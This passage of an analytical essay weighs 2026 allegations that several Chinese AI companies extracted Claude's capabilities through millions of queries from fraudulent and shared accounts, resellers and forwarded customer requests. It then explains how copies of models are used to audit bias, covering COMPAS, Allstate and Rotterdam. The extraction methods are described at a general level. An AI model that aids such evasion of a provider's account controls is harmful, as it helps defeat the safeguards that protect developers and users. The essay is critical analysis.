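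In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model, to build its new model, Kimi K3. He presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's answers to build K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

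On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses outside China), and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), with new counts for five companies. The daily averages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's totals and assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

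| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million | period not given |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million | period not given |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 | period not given |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
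| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The column's total would be meaningless because the two Alibaba periods overlap and the others range from two weeks to three months. The averages are more informative. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February count in just over four hours.

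### What the companies asked Claude to do

The campaigns repeatedly targeted coding, the use of software tools and long tasks with many steps. Anthropic says the February campaigns concentrated on these because they are where Claude differs most from its rivals. They are also what business customers pay for. The companies behind the campaigns sent thousands of near-identical requests for good work in these few profitable fields. An auditor would instead have asked about loan applicants or job candidates, and someone preparing an attack on Claude would have looked for inputs that make it fail.

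More unusually, DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic believes this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored subjects. If so, DeepSeek wanted to use Claude's skill with language without copying how Claude discusses those subjects.

The timing of MiniMax's requests also suggests that it wanted accuracy rather than fidelity. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This makes sense for a company that wants to train on the best model available, but not for one that needs a faithful replica of the older model, since the new model's answers would make the replica less faithful. The same applies to DeepSeek and Moonshot if the NSA, CISA and FBI are right that both drew on Claude, GPT,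 Gemini and Grok, because a model trained on the answers of four rival products can't be a faithful copy of any of them.

Much of the traffic used Claude for work that a developer would otherwise give to paid experts or to a model of its own, rather than just to collect answers to questions. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains that some of this grading needs a strong model. Anyone can check a simple sum, but it takes a very capable grader to judge whether a program still works after all of it has been translated into another programming language. Zhipu sent over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June, and Anthropic says most of them cleaned up material that Zhipu had already distilled.

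Other conduct suggests that the companies were short of prompts. A simple prompt is easy to write, but a realistic programming task needs files, tools and a way to check the result. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects writes in *How distillation is used today* that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. That would explain why SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A transcript contains a real user's task and Claude's answer, and the buyer doesn't need an account.

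Xiaomi took its users' coding sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to collect such sessions, because most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending. The timing is suggestive, but companies also offer free trials for ordinary reasons.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and passed some of their customers' requests to Claude while the customers waited. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, including customers' private data, through 5,380 accounts. It showed Claude's replies to people who thought they were using Kimi and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek picked out people who were using its models through coding tools. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, distinguishes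 this from distillation because a distilled model answers by itself once trained, whereas a service that forwards requests needs Claude every time.

Forwarding could be meant to give customers better answers or to gather real tasks with good solutions. DeepSeek's preference for coding users fits either purpose. For Moonshot, at least, forwarding was probably a minor part of the traffic, about an eighth of the daily average if those ten days were typical.

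MiniMax's reselling business is harder to interpret. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect customers' exchanges with the models. That may be right, but a reseller in China also has an obvious commercial reason to offer only American models, since customers can get the Chinese ones directly.

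Some of the accused used Claude as an ordinary engineering tool. Alibaba's staff used it to help build the company's training infrastructure and research new model designs, and SenseTime's staff used it to write the distillation software. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it regards this use as unauthorised too, but a company that uses a model to write software is not necessarily copying the model.

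Nearly all of this evidence fits the motive of saving development costs. The companies wanted accuracy in commercially valuable fields, took answers from whichever model was best, and could afford millions of queries. Zhipu's interest in cyber abilities is a partial exception, although a security product would also need those abilities.

There is less evidence about the Chinese state's motives. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that this is a hedged claim about awareness and does not say the government directed anything. CNAS places distillation within the Communist Party's strategy and cites the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models. But that use is evidence of what others did with the models after their release, and a company that distils to win customers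 may well produce a model an army can use.

### How far to trust the evidence

Nearly all the evidence comes from the targeted companies and one government. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China. In its February announcement, it argued that the attacks strengthen the case for those controls because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. It has made a similar argument in a policy essay, which credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent but says they have stayed competitive through loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation.

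Anthropic attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" using network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It matched the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced it to specific researchers at DeepSeek. This is much stronger evidence than a guess based on the style of the prompts, but Anthropic described it without publishing it, so outsiders can't check it.

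Shared accounts make the counts less certain. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies were customers of the same resellers, so it takes judgement to decide which requests belong to whom. Although the think tank SCSP is alarmed by the campaigns, its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that the figures are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

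There are also reasons to take the accusations seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek. Anthropic gains little commercially by admitting that Alibaba got 151 million exchanges past its defences. Its claims are specific enough to be embarrassing if false. For example, it says Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts.

The joint advisory is less reliable in its details. The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Here is when the models on the list came out:

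| Model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not the names of OpenAI products. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. So at most three of the twelve models could have helped to train the version of R1 that shook the stock market in January 2025.

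The agencies may have been counting later versions, since DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August. But that would not explain why they list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released at the end of September, well after the "mid-2025" in which they say the distilling ended. Perhaps they merged a list of every model DeepSeek had ever queried with a sentence about its two most famous products. If so, the list may be good evidence that DeepSeek queried these models, but it is poor evidence of how DeepSeek made R1.

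The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone run, modify and build on it. Moonshot could have downloaded the model and generated as much text as it liked on its own machines, without doing anything covert. GPT-oss-20b therefore does not belong in a document about the extraction of "restricted proprietary functionalities".

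The agencies also state that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report, published two days later, does not support this. It says that only one distillation case involved models of the Fable or Mythos class, and it describes Zhipu as trying to distil Fable and giving up. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus, an older and less capable line. The agencies may have had other sources, but Anthropic was best placed to see Moonshot querying Fable and did not report it.

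They also complain that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it acquired through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had already said that the figure covered only the model's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments. It was therefore not the full cost of developing the model, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

These errors weaken the advisory's claims about which Chinese models resulted from the campaigns. Those claims go beyond Anthropic's evidence, which is that companies queried American models. The errors do not disprove that the campaigns happened.

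### What the accused say, and what their accusers do

The companies have mostly stayed silent. None of the three labs had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* went to press in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter, and The Next Web reported that none of the six companies in the September advisory answered requests for comment. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's September report, according to 林, and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry sent outside office hours. A lawyer would advise silence whether a company was innocent or guilty, so it is weak evidence of either.

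Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation Kratsios made in July. Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Xian wrote that the accusation would mean Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in 15 days, which would be "Guinness World Record stuff". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

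Xian's arithmetic rules out building K3 from Fable's answers, but it does not quite rule out a last round of fine-tuning on them, which can take days. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether Moonshot could have used Fable at all. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3 or on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Xian's reply also does not address Opus, the model that Anthropic says Moonshot was querying from May to July.

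China's government denies the charge in general terms. In July, it insisted that the country's AI companies had made their progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). After the September advisory, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called China's AI development "the result of high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolise the industry. Neither ministry addressed particular accounts or dates in the remarks these outlets reported.

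Western developers distil too. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models, and objected only to unauthorised distillation by competitors. Western companies also learn from models they do not own. Musk's "Partly", about whether xAI had done this with OpenAI's models, is the plainest admission. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, by a Zyphra employee, denies that Chinese companies are doing anything "qualitatively different". Lambert wrote in February that American academics and open-model builders used to worry about breaking the terms of service, and that no provider had acted against any of the smaller groups.

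American laboratories also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for its model Inkling. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that this was legal because Moonshot had published the model openly, while the same use of GPT or Claude would have been prohibited. If Kimi learned from Claude, Thinking Machines may have gained some of Claude's ability without breaking a contract itself.

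These comparisons weaken the claim that distilling a rival's model is a distinctively Chinese practice. They do not justify using fake accounts or stolen payment cards, which neither Lambert nor the Zyphra employee admits to doing.

### How much of the progress came from distillation

The agencies argue from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. CNAS reasons similarly that these are competent firms in a fierce market, so distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not benefit them. This is a good argument that distillation is worth the money, but it does not show that distillation is the core of their strategy, because companies also spend heavily on useful supplements.

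CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has said that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes to mean distillation. It adds that China's industry for selling expert-written training data is less developed than that of the United States, so Chinese model developers may be getting such data from American models. Both points make it plausible that Chinese developers depend on distillation, but neither measures how much.

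CNAS exaggerates in its one calculation. It takes Lambert's estimate that the February campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, and states that even a third of this would exceed R1's fine-tuning data, about 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". A third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times as much, or roughly one order of magnitude. The three companies also collected different amounts. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumed, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

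Lambert concluded in February that DeepSeek's querying would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that the amount of querying by Moonshot and MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. His team had used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens for its Olmo 3 model and would have considered a set ten times that size reasonable. He still did not think distillation was "a crucial factor", partly because using one model's answers to improve another is difficult. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model unexpectedly makes the student model worse.

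The September figures are much larger. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Even if nine-tenths of those tokens were programming help, grading and repetition, the rest would equal Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax combined. The February judgement about volume therefore does not apply to Alibaba.

Lambert's other argument does not depend on volume. Like the Zyphra employee, Lambert sees distilled answers as a starting point for reinforcement learning. They help most early in fine-tuning, or when a company enters a field where it has little experience. Developers now get more of a model's ability from the later stages than they used to, so Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. The strongest model is often not the best teacher either: the open projects that publish their methods have struggled to get good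 results from the leading models, and a smaller one often works better. (This early stage may also explain why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. A student trained to predict Claude's text word by word learns its name along with everything else.)

The evidence on computing power also suggests that the companies do much of their own research. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A company that only copied would need few experiments. But Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two combined, and distillation lets them use Anthropic's chips for the price of an API call. In written testimony to Congress, Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, describes distillation as one of several ways Chinese laboratories cope with scarce computing, alongside techniques such as storing a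 model's weights at lower precision. Epoch AI estimates that distillation brings a several-fold saving, which would help a lot but probably not close a tenfold gap.

Measurements of the gap do not settle the matter. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. One would expect a steady lag from copiers, but also from capable researchers with fewer chips. SCSP read approximate values from a chart of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. By that reading, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The lead widened in the year when, according to the agencies, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all distilling. It might have widened more without distillation, but the chart does not support the "core" claim.

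Several observers concluded from Kimi K3 that Chinese companies can do far more than copy. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that the model's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. In Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Chan says the model proves that Chinese capabilities are "not just derived from distillation". Just Security, an American law and policy journal, says that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". All three statements can be true, because they only rule out distillation or engineering as the sole explanation. The dispute is about how much each contributed.

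CNAS explains why nobody has measured that share. A researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. That requires the company's private data and base model, plus training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't work either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which are perhaps the easiest abilities to distil but also the ones a company with limited money would develop first.

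The independent estimates therefore suggest that distillation speeds up these companies' work considerably, most of all in coding and other skills they have targeted, and that some companies rely on it more than others. This is a weaker claim than the agencies make. A real test of it would come if American providers managed to shut the companies out. The Zyphra employee expects this would not hamper them massively. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt the independent laboratories most and the big technology companies least. By Anthropic's count, however, the heaviest user of distillation was Alibaba, one of the biggest technology companies.

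## How can a copy reveal a model's bias?

An auditor wants to see a model's decisions as they are, including unfair ones, whereas the companies that queried Claude wanted its best answers. A copy makes the model's decisions much easier to study because the auditor can ask it as many questions as they like. If the copy is simple enough, the auditor can also look inside it to see how it decides, as with the two-fact lending formula, where $w_2$ gave the effect of living in district D. Two real applicants rarely differ in only one detail, but the auditor can create such a pair by changing only a real applicant's sex or address, then check whether the copy's decision changes.

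Many auditors cannot query the target, so several of the best-known audits used records of its past decisions instead.

### The demographic parity gap

The simplest measure of unequal treatment is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share who get the favourable decision. For groups A and B,

$$\text{gap}=\Pr[\text{favourable}\mid A]-\Pr[\text{favourable}\mid B].$$

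Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, 900 from the majority and 100 from a minority. The bank's model approves 540 of the majority applicants (60 per cent) and 40 of the minority applicants (40 per cent), a gap of 20 percentage points.

The city of Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that it flagged 53.04 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58 per cent of Dutch ones. Not being flagged is the favourable decision, so non-Dutch applicants received it 18.46 percentage points less often.

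A gap in flag rates does not prove that a model is unfair, because one group may have more applications that need checking. In Amsterdam, a third of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were mistaken, against 39.6 per cent of the flags on Dutch applicants. By that measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. But among people whose applications were in order, the model flagged 43.88 per cent of the non-Dutch and 25.86 per cent of the Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications warrant investigation, narrowing one of these differences tends to widen another.

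The parity gap is practical for an auditor with a copy because it requires only the model's decisions and each person's group. To count mistaken decisions, the auditor also needs to know the truth about each case, which a copy can't supply.

### Distill-and-Compare

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to find what drives a score without querying the model that produced it. The method starts from a table that contains some facts about each person, the score the model gave them, and what happened to them afterwards, such as whether a borrower defaulted.

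They first train a copy, which they call the mimic model, to reproduce the scores. If $S(x_t)$ is the target's score for person $t$ and $\hat S(x_t)$ is the copy's, training makes the average squared error over all $T$ people as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(S(x_t)-\hat S(x_t)\bigr)^2.$$

The copy has to be readable, so they use a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact:

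$$\hat S=h_0+h_1(\text{age})+h_2(\text{race})+h_3(\text{prior offences})+\dots$$

Each $h$ can be a curve of almost any shape, and the auditor can plot it. The model can also include terms for pairs of facts that matter in combination.

Next, Tan and colleagues train a second model of the same kind, on the same facts about the same people, to predict the real outcomes. Then they subtract one model's curves from the other's. Suppose the copy of a lender's model takes 1 off the log-odds of repayment for living in district D, while the outcome model takes off only 0.2. The lender is penalising residents of D by 0.8 more than their repayment record warrants. They put a confidence interval around each difference to avoid mistaking noise for a real difference.

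The subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same scale. With a risk score that the Chicago police used, people's actual risk barely rose until the score reached 350, then climbed steeply. In cases like this, the researchers first transform the scores so that equal steps in the score correspond to equal steps in the log-odds of the outcome.

They also give the copy facts such as race and sex, even when the target model does not use them. A lender that ignores race can still treat racial groups differently through income or education, and leaving race out of the audit would make this harder to see.

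Tan and colleagues tried the method on four data sets, two of which came with known answers. For the first of these two, other researchers had published a formula that scored how likely people stopped by New York police were to be carrying a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues applied the formula to 126,457 stops and trained a copy to predict the scores from 40 facts about each stop. The copy recovered those point values and gave the other facts no weight.

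The Chicago score rated people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The published data held 16 facts about each person, but the police said the score used only eight. A copy of the model gave weight to only those eight, which did not include race or sex. This supports the police's account, though any of the eight could still be a proxy for race.

The third data set came from Lending Club, an online lender. Loans to people with mortgages were especially likely to default if issued in 2007 or 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis. The lender's score reflected this only weakly, perhaps because Lending Club was slow to update it.

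The fourth was COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. As the table shows, COMPAS was much harder to copy than the others. The percentages are calculated from each copy's typical (root-mean-square) error and the range of the score.

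| Score | What it predicts | Typical error of the copy | Error as a share of the range | Sign of missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York stops | Carrying a weapon | 0.00 on a scale of 0–5 | 0% | None |
| Chicago police | Involvement in a shooting | 17.2 on a scale of 0–500 | 3% | Little |
| Lending Club | Default on a loan | 2.6 on a scale of 2–36 | 8% | None |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 2.0 on a scale of 1–10 | 22% | Yes |

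In the COMPAS comparison, the two models showed similar effects for prior offences and for age between 20 and 70. They differed for people over 70 and for those aged 18 and 19, to whom COMPAS appeared to assign low risk although the outcomes suggested that their risk was highest. The copy rated African Americans and women as riskier than the outcomes warranted, and white defendants and men as less risky.

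Some of these groups were small, with only 3 per cent of the defendants aged between 18 and 20 and 0.5 per cent over 70. The outcomes are also an imperfect standard, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, because past discrimination may have affected them. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome model also learns that disparity, and the comparison understates the bias in the score.

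The last column of the table reports a test for missing facts. If the target used a fact that helps predict the outcome but that the auditor doesn't have, both of the auditor's models should tend to go wrong on the same people, because both lack that fact. For COMPAS, the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13, which is small but clearly above zero. For the other three scores, it was close to zero.

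Two further checks suggested that the COMPAS data lacked something important. A more powerful type of model copied the score no better. More data of the same kind would have helped very little, since adding 3,000 defendants reduced the typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

The test detects a missing fact only if that fact predicts the outcome, a limitation that matters for auditors. If a score penalised people for something unrelated to reoffending, the outcome model would be no less accurate without that information. The errors would not correlate, so the test would miss it.

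### What the COMPAS copies can and cannot prove

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that missing data invalidate this kind of analysis. The COMPAS questionnaire collects 137 variables. Even after adding county records to ProPublica's data, they had none of the 12 items on work and education that feed into the score and none of the 10 on drug use. If COMPAS gives unemployed people worse scores and young defendants are more often unemployed, a copy without employment data will attribute some of the effect to age. The same can happen with race. The copy's scores might be close to those of COMPAS even though its explanation of them is wrong.

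Rudin and colleagues tried to get around this by using the owner's published description of the score. According to that description, COMPAS adds up separate parts, and only the parts for age can lower the total. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone whose other parts are all at their minimum, which leaves only the effect of age. When they plotted these lowest scores, the raw score fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The formula in the owner's guide implied a straight line.

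Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age part of the COMPAS score and tried to predict the rest, with and without race. Race made little difference. The most accurate of their four methods had a typical error of 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. ProPublica had reported a substantial effect of race, but had sorted defendants into three broad age bands, which Rudin and colleagues think was too crude.

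Their reconstruction also rests on assumptions. One is that, at almost every age, the data include someone with the minimum value for every other part of the score. They could check this for criminal history but not for work or drug use, and they say that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

Northpointe (now equivant), the company that owns COMPAS, objected that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken an informal description for the full technical one. They answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), "It is an equation!" They took the company's objection as a sign that it may transform age non-linearly, as their reconstruction had suggested. Northpointe also told them that the score counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges, an error they could not see from the scores alone. When they redid the analysis with arrests, the effect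 of criminal history became somewhat clearer.

equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* states that race is not an input to the assessment. That is compatible with all of these findings, since a score can depend on race through other facts.

ProPublica could measure the difference between Black and white defendants' COMPAS scores without a copy of the model, because its data contained the real scores. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Much of the dispute is about why Black defendants get higher scores. Rudin and colleagues show that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, so the disparity alone does not prove that race or a close proxy for it is the cause.

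A copy can help explain the difference, but more than one explanation fits COMPAS. For each model of COMPAS that used race, Rudin and colleagues found another that was nearly as accurate without it. An auditor who has only one of these models, and knows only how closely it matches COMPAS, cannot tell whether it explains the score correctly. On this evidence, Tan and colleagues' finding about race is a good reason to demand the full formula, but it doesn't reliably show what the formula contains.

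### Allstate's "suckers list"

In the Allstate case, the journalists had nearly all the facts they needed. The Markup (2020), a newsroom that investigates technology, and Consumer Reports searched hundreds of documents Allstate had filed with state regulators. A Maryland filing listed the current and proposed car insurance prices of 92,792 customers. It was in a public database because the state's regulators had asked for more detail than Allstate originally provided. The journalists did not query Allstate's model or take any file from the company.

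Allstate had recalculated every customer's price from a new estimate of their risk. It proposed to move customers towards the new prices gradually, at a pace that depended partly on how likely each was to leave. To find out what set the pace, the journalists trained a decision tree, limited to three levels of questions, to predict whether a customer would get a discount, a small increase or a large one. They trained it on 80 per cent of the customers, and it was right for 99.69 per cent of the rest.

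Some of that accuracy was easy to achieve because the journalists had given the tree the difference between each customer's current and recalculated prices, which immediately shows who is due a discount. Large increases mattered most and were harder to predict, since only 2 per cent of customers faced one, but the tree identified 356 of the 366 cases in the test group.

The analysis showed that customers who were already paying more than $1,883.97 every six months, and were due an increase of at least $381, faced rises of up to 20 per cent. Other customers' increases stopped at about 5 per cent. The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. No discount exceeded half a per cent, even for people whom Allstate's own figures showed to be heavily overcharged.

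The pattern summarises the algorithm's results without reproducing its workings, which involved dozens of inputs and a 1,101-page table of individual factors. About 200 customers did not fit the pattern. One of them is the journalists' own example, a 42-year-old woman who was paying $1,885.32, which was $1.35 above the cut-off. Under Allstate's recalculation she was due a rise of $1,167, but her proposed increase was only $86.

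The large increases Allstate proposed fell disproportionately on men, customers aged 41 to 62 and people in areas where more than three-quarters of residents were not white. The journalists calculated this from the proposed prices, so mistakes in the tree could not have distorted it. The filing did not record customers' race, so the finding on race describes their neighbourhoods.

Maryland rejected Allstate's plan as discriminatory in 2014. Allstate called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because it had never used the plan. According to The Markup, public records showed that Allstate's plans in at least ten other states mentioned similar models, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they worked the same way.

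### Rotterdam's fraud model

Journalists obtained a model from the Dutch city of Rotterdam without stealing it. The city used the model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, about 1,000 of them a year. Lighthouse Reports sent records requests to governments across Europe, and Rotterdam handed over the model file after about a year of negotiation. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but accidentally included it, without names or addresses, in the source code of charts it sent to the journalists. It later asked them to delete the data, but they had decided to keep it until publication.

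An auditor who has the original model doesn't need to worry about how closely a copy matches it. But this model was hard to interpret because it combined 500 decision trees and used 315 facts about each person. The journalists studied it mostly by changing details in people's data and running the model on the altered data.

Researchers first compared the groups as they were in the data. Then they made two versions of the data set, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both. The first comparison shows how differently the model treats two groups, and the second shows how much of that difference comes from the characteristic itself.

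Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. When the journalists changed only whether people had a child, the over-representation fell to 1.09 times. Most of the original difference must therefore have come from other facts that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changing only the recorded gender produced a difference of almost 0.02, so other facts about the women had been lowering their scores.

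Changing all the facts about language ability together had a much larger effect. The same people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged when described as having poor Dutch as when described as having good Dutch. The journalists also combined characteristics. Describing everyone as a migrant mother made a flag more than five times as likely as describing everyone as a single Dutch man.

Some of these invented people are very unlikely to exist, such as a person over 60 with a small child, so the model's scores for them may mean little. The training data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken the rules, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880, yet age affected the score more than anything else.

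Even with the original file, the journalists could not determine whether the higher scores were justified, because the city withheld information on who had actually committed fraud. Rotterdam accepted their overall findings, however, and said it had suspended the model after its own tests revealed bias that it could not remove.

### When a copy misleads

Few auditors get this much. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that American agencies regularly refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. When a privacy group asked for validation test results for one fraud-detection product, agencies ignored the request or called the results proprietary. If the model has an API, the auditor can train a copy on its answers, though this may breach the owner's terms. The copy's predictions will differ from the target's for some people, and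 it matters a great deal which people those are.

Suppose the two disagree about a share $D$ of everyone, and the smaller group is a share $p$ of the population. Let $D_s$ be the part of $D$ that falls in the smaller group and $D_l$ the part in the larger. The copy's approval rate can be wrong by at most $D_s/p$ in the smaller group and $D_l/(1-p)$ in the larger. Since $p$ is at most one half,

$$|\text{error in the gap}|\;\le\;\frac{D_s}{p}+\frac{D_l}{1-p}\;\le\;\frac{D}{p}.$$

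With $D=0.05$ and $p=0.10$, the gap can be wrong by 50 percentage points. In the example of the bank with 1,000 applicants, a copy with 95 per cent fidelity disagrees with the bank's model about 50 people. If all 50 are minority applicants whom the bank refused and the copy approves, the copy approves 90 of the 100 minority applicants instead of 40. The copy then shows a gap of 30 points in the minority's favour, when the bank's actual gap was 20 points against the minority.

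This is the worst case. If the copy wrongly approves about as many people in each group as it wrongly refuses, the errors largely cancel out. But a copy is likely to be least reliable for the smaller group, because it has fewer examples of that group to learn from. A thousand random queries about the bank's applicants would include only about 100 from the minority. A fidelity of 95 per cent is also not especially low, since the copies that Jagielski and colleagues made of their clothing classifier had slightly lower fidelity.

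An auditor can get a much tighter bound by measuring fidelity in each group separately. If the copy agrees with the target on 98 per cent of the people in each group, its approval rate for either group can differ from the target's by at most 2 percentage points. The gap between the two rates can therefore be off by at most 4 points, however small the minority is. The auditor needs enough test queries about the minority, which means deliberately sampling more of its members than a random draw would.

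Testing a copy on invented people carries a further risk, because matching the original model on real applicants is weak evidence that the copy will match it on unusual combinations of facts. Rotterdam's journalists saw the real model's response to a 60-year-old with a small child, but a copy would have given them only an estimate of that response.

A copy can need many queries before it gets the size of a bias right, as an experiment from January 2026 shows. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) built a hate-speech classifier from a small language model and deliberately biased it by flipping some of the labels on training comments about marginalised groups. They measured how often it scored a toxic comment above a harmless one, and found that this rate differed by about 0.14 between comments about different groups. (This is a gap in ranking quality, so the $D/p$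 bound does not apply to it.) They then trained a copy on the classifier's answers and checked it as the number of queries grew.

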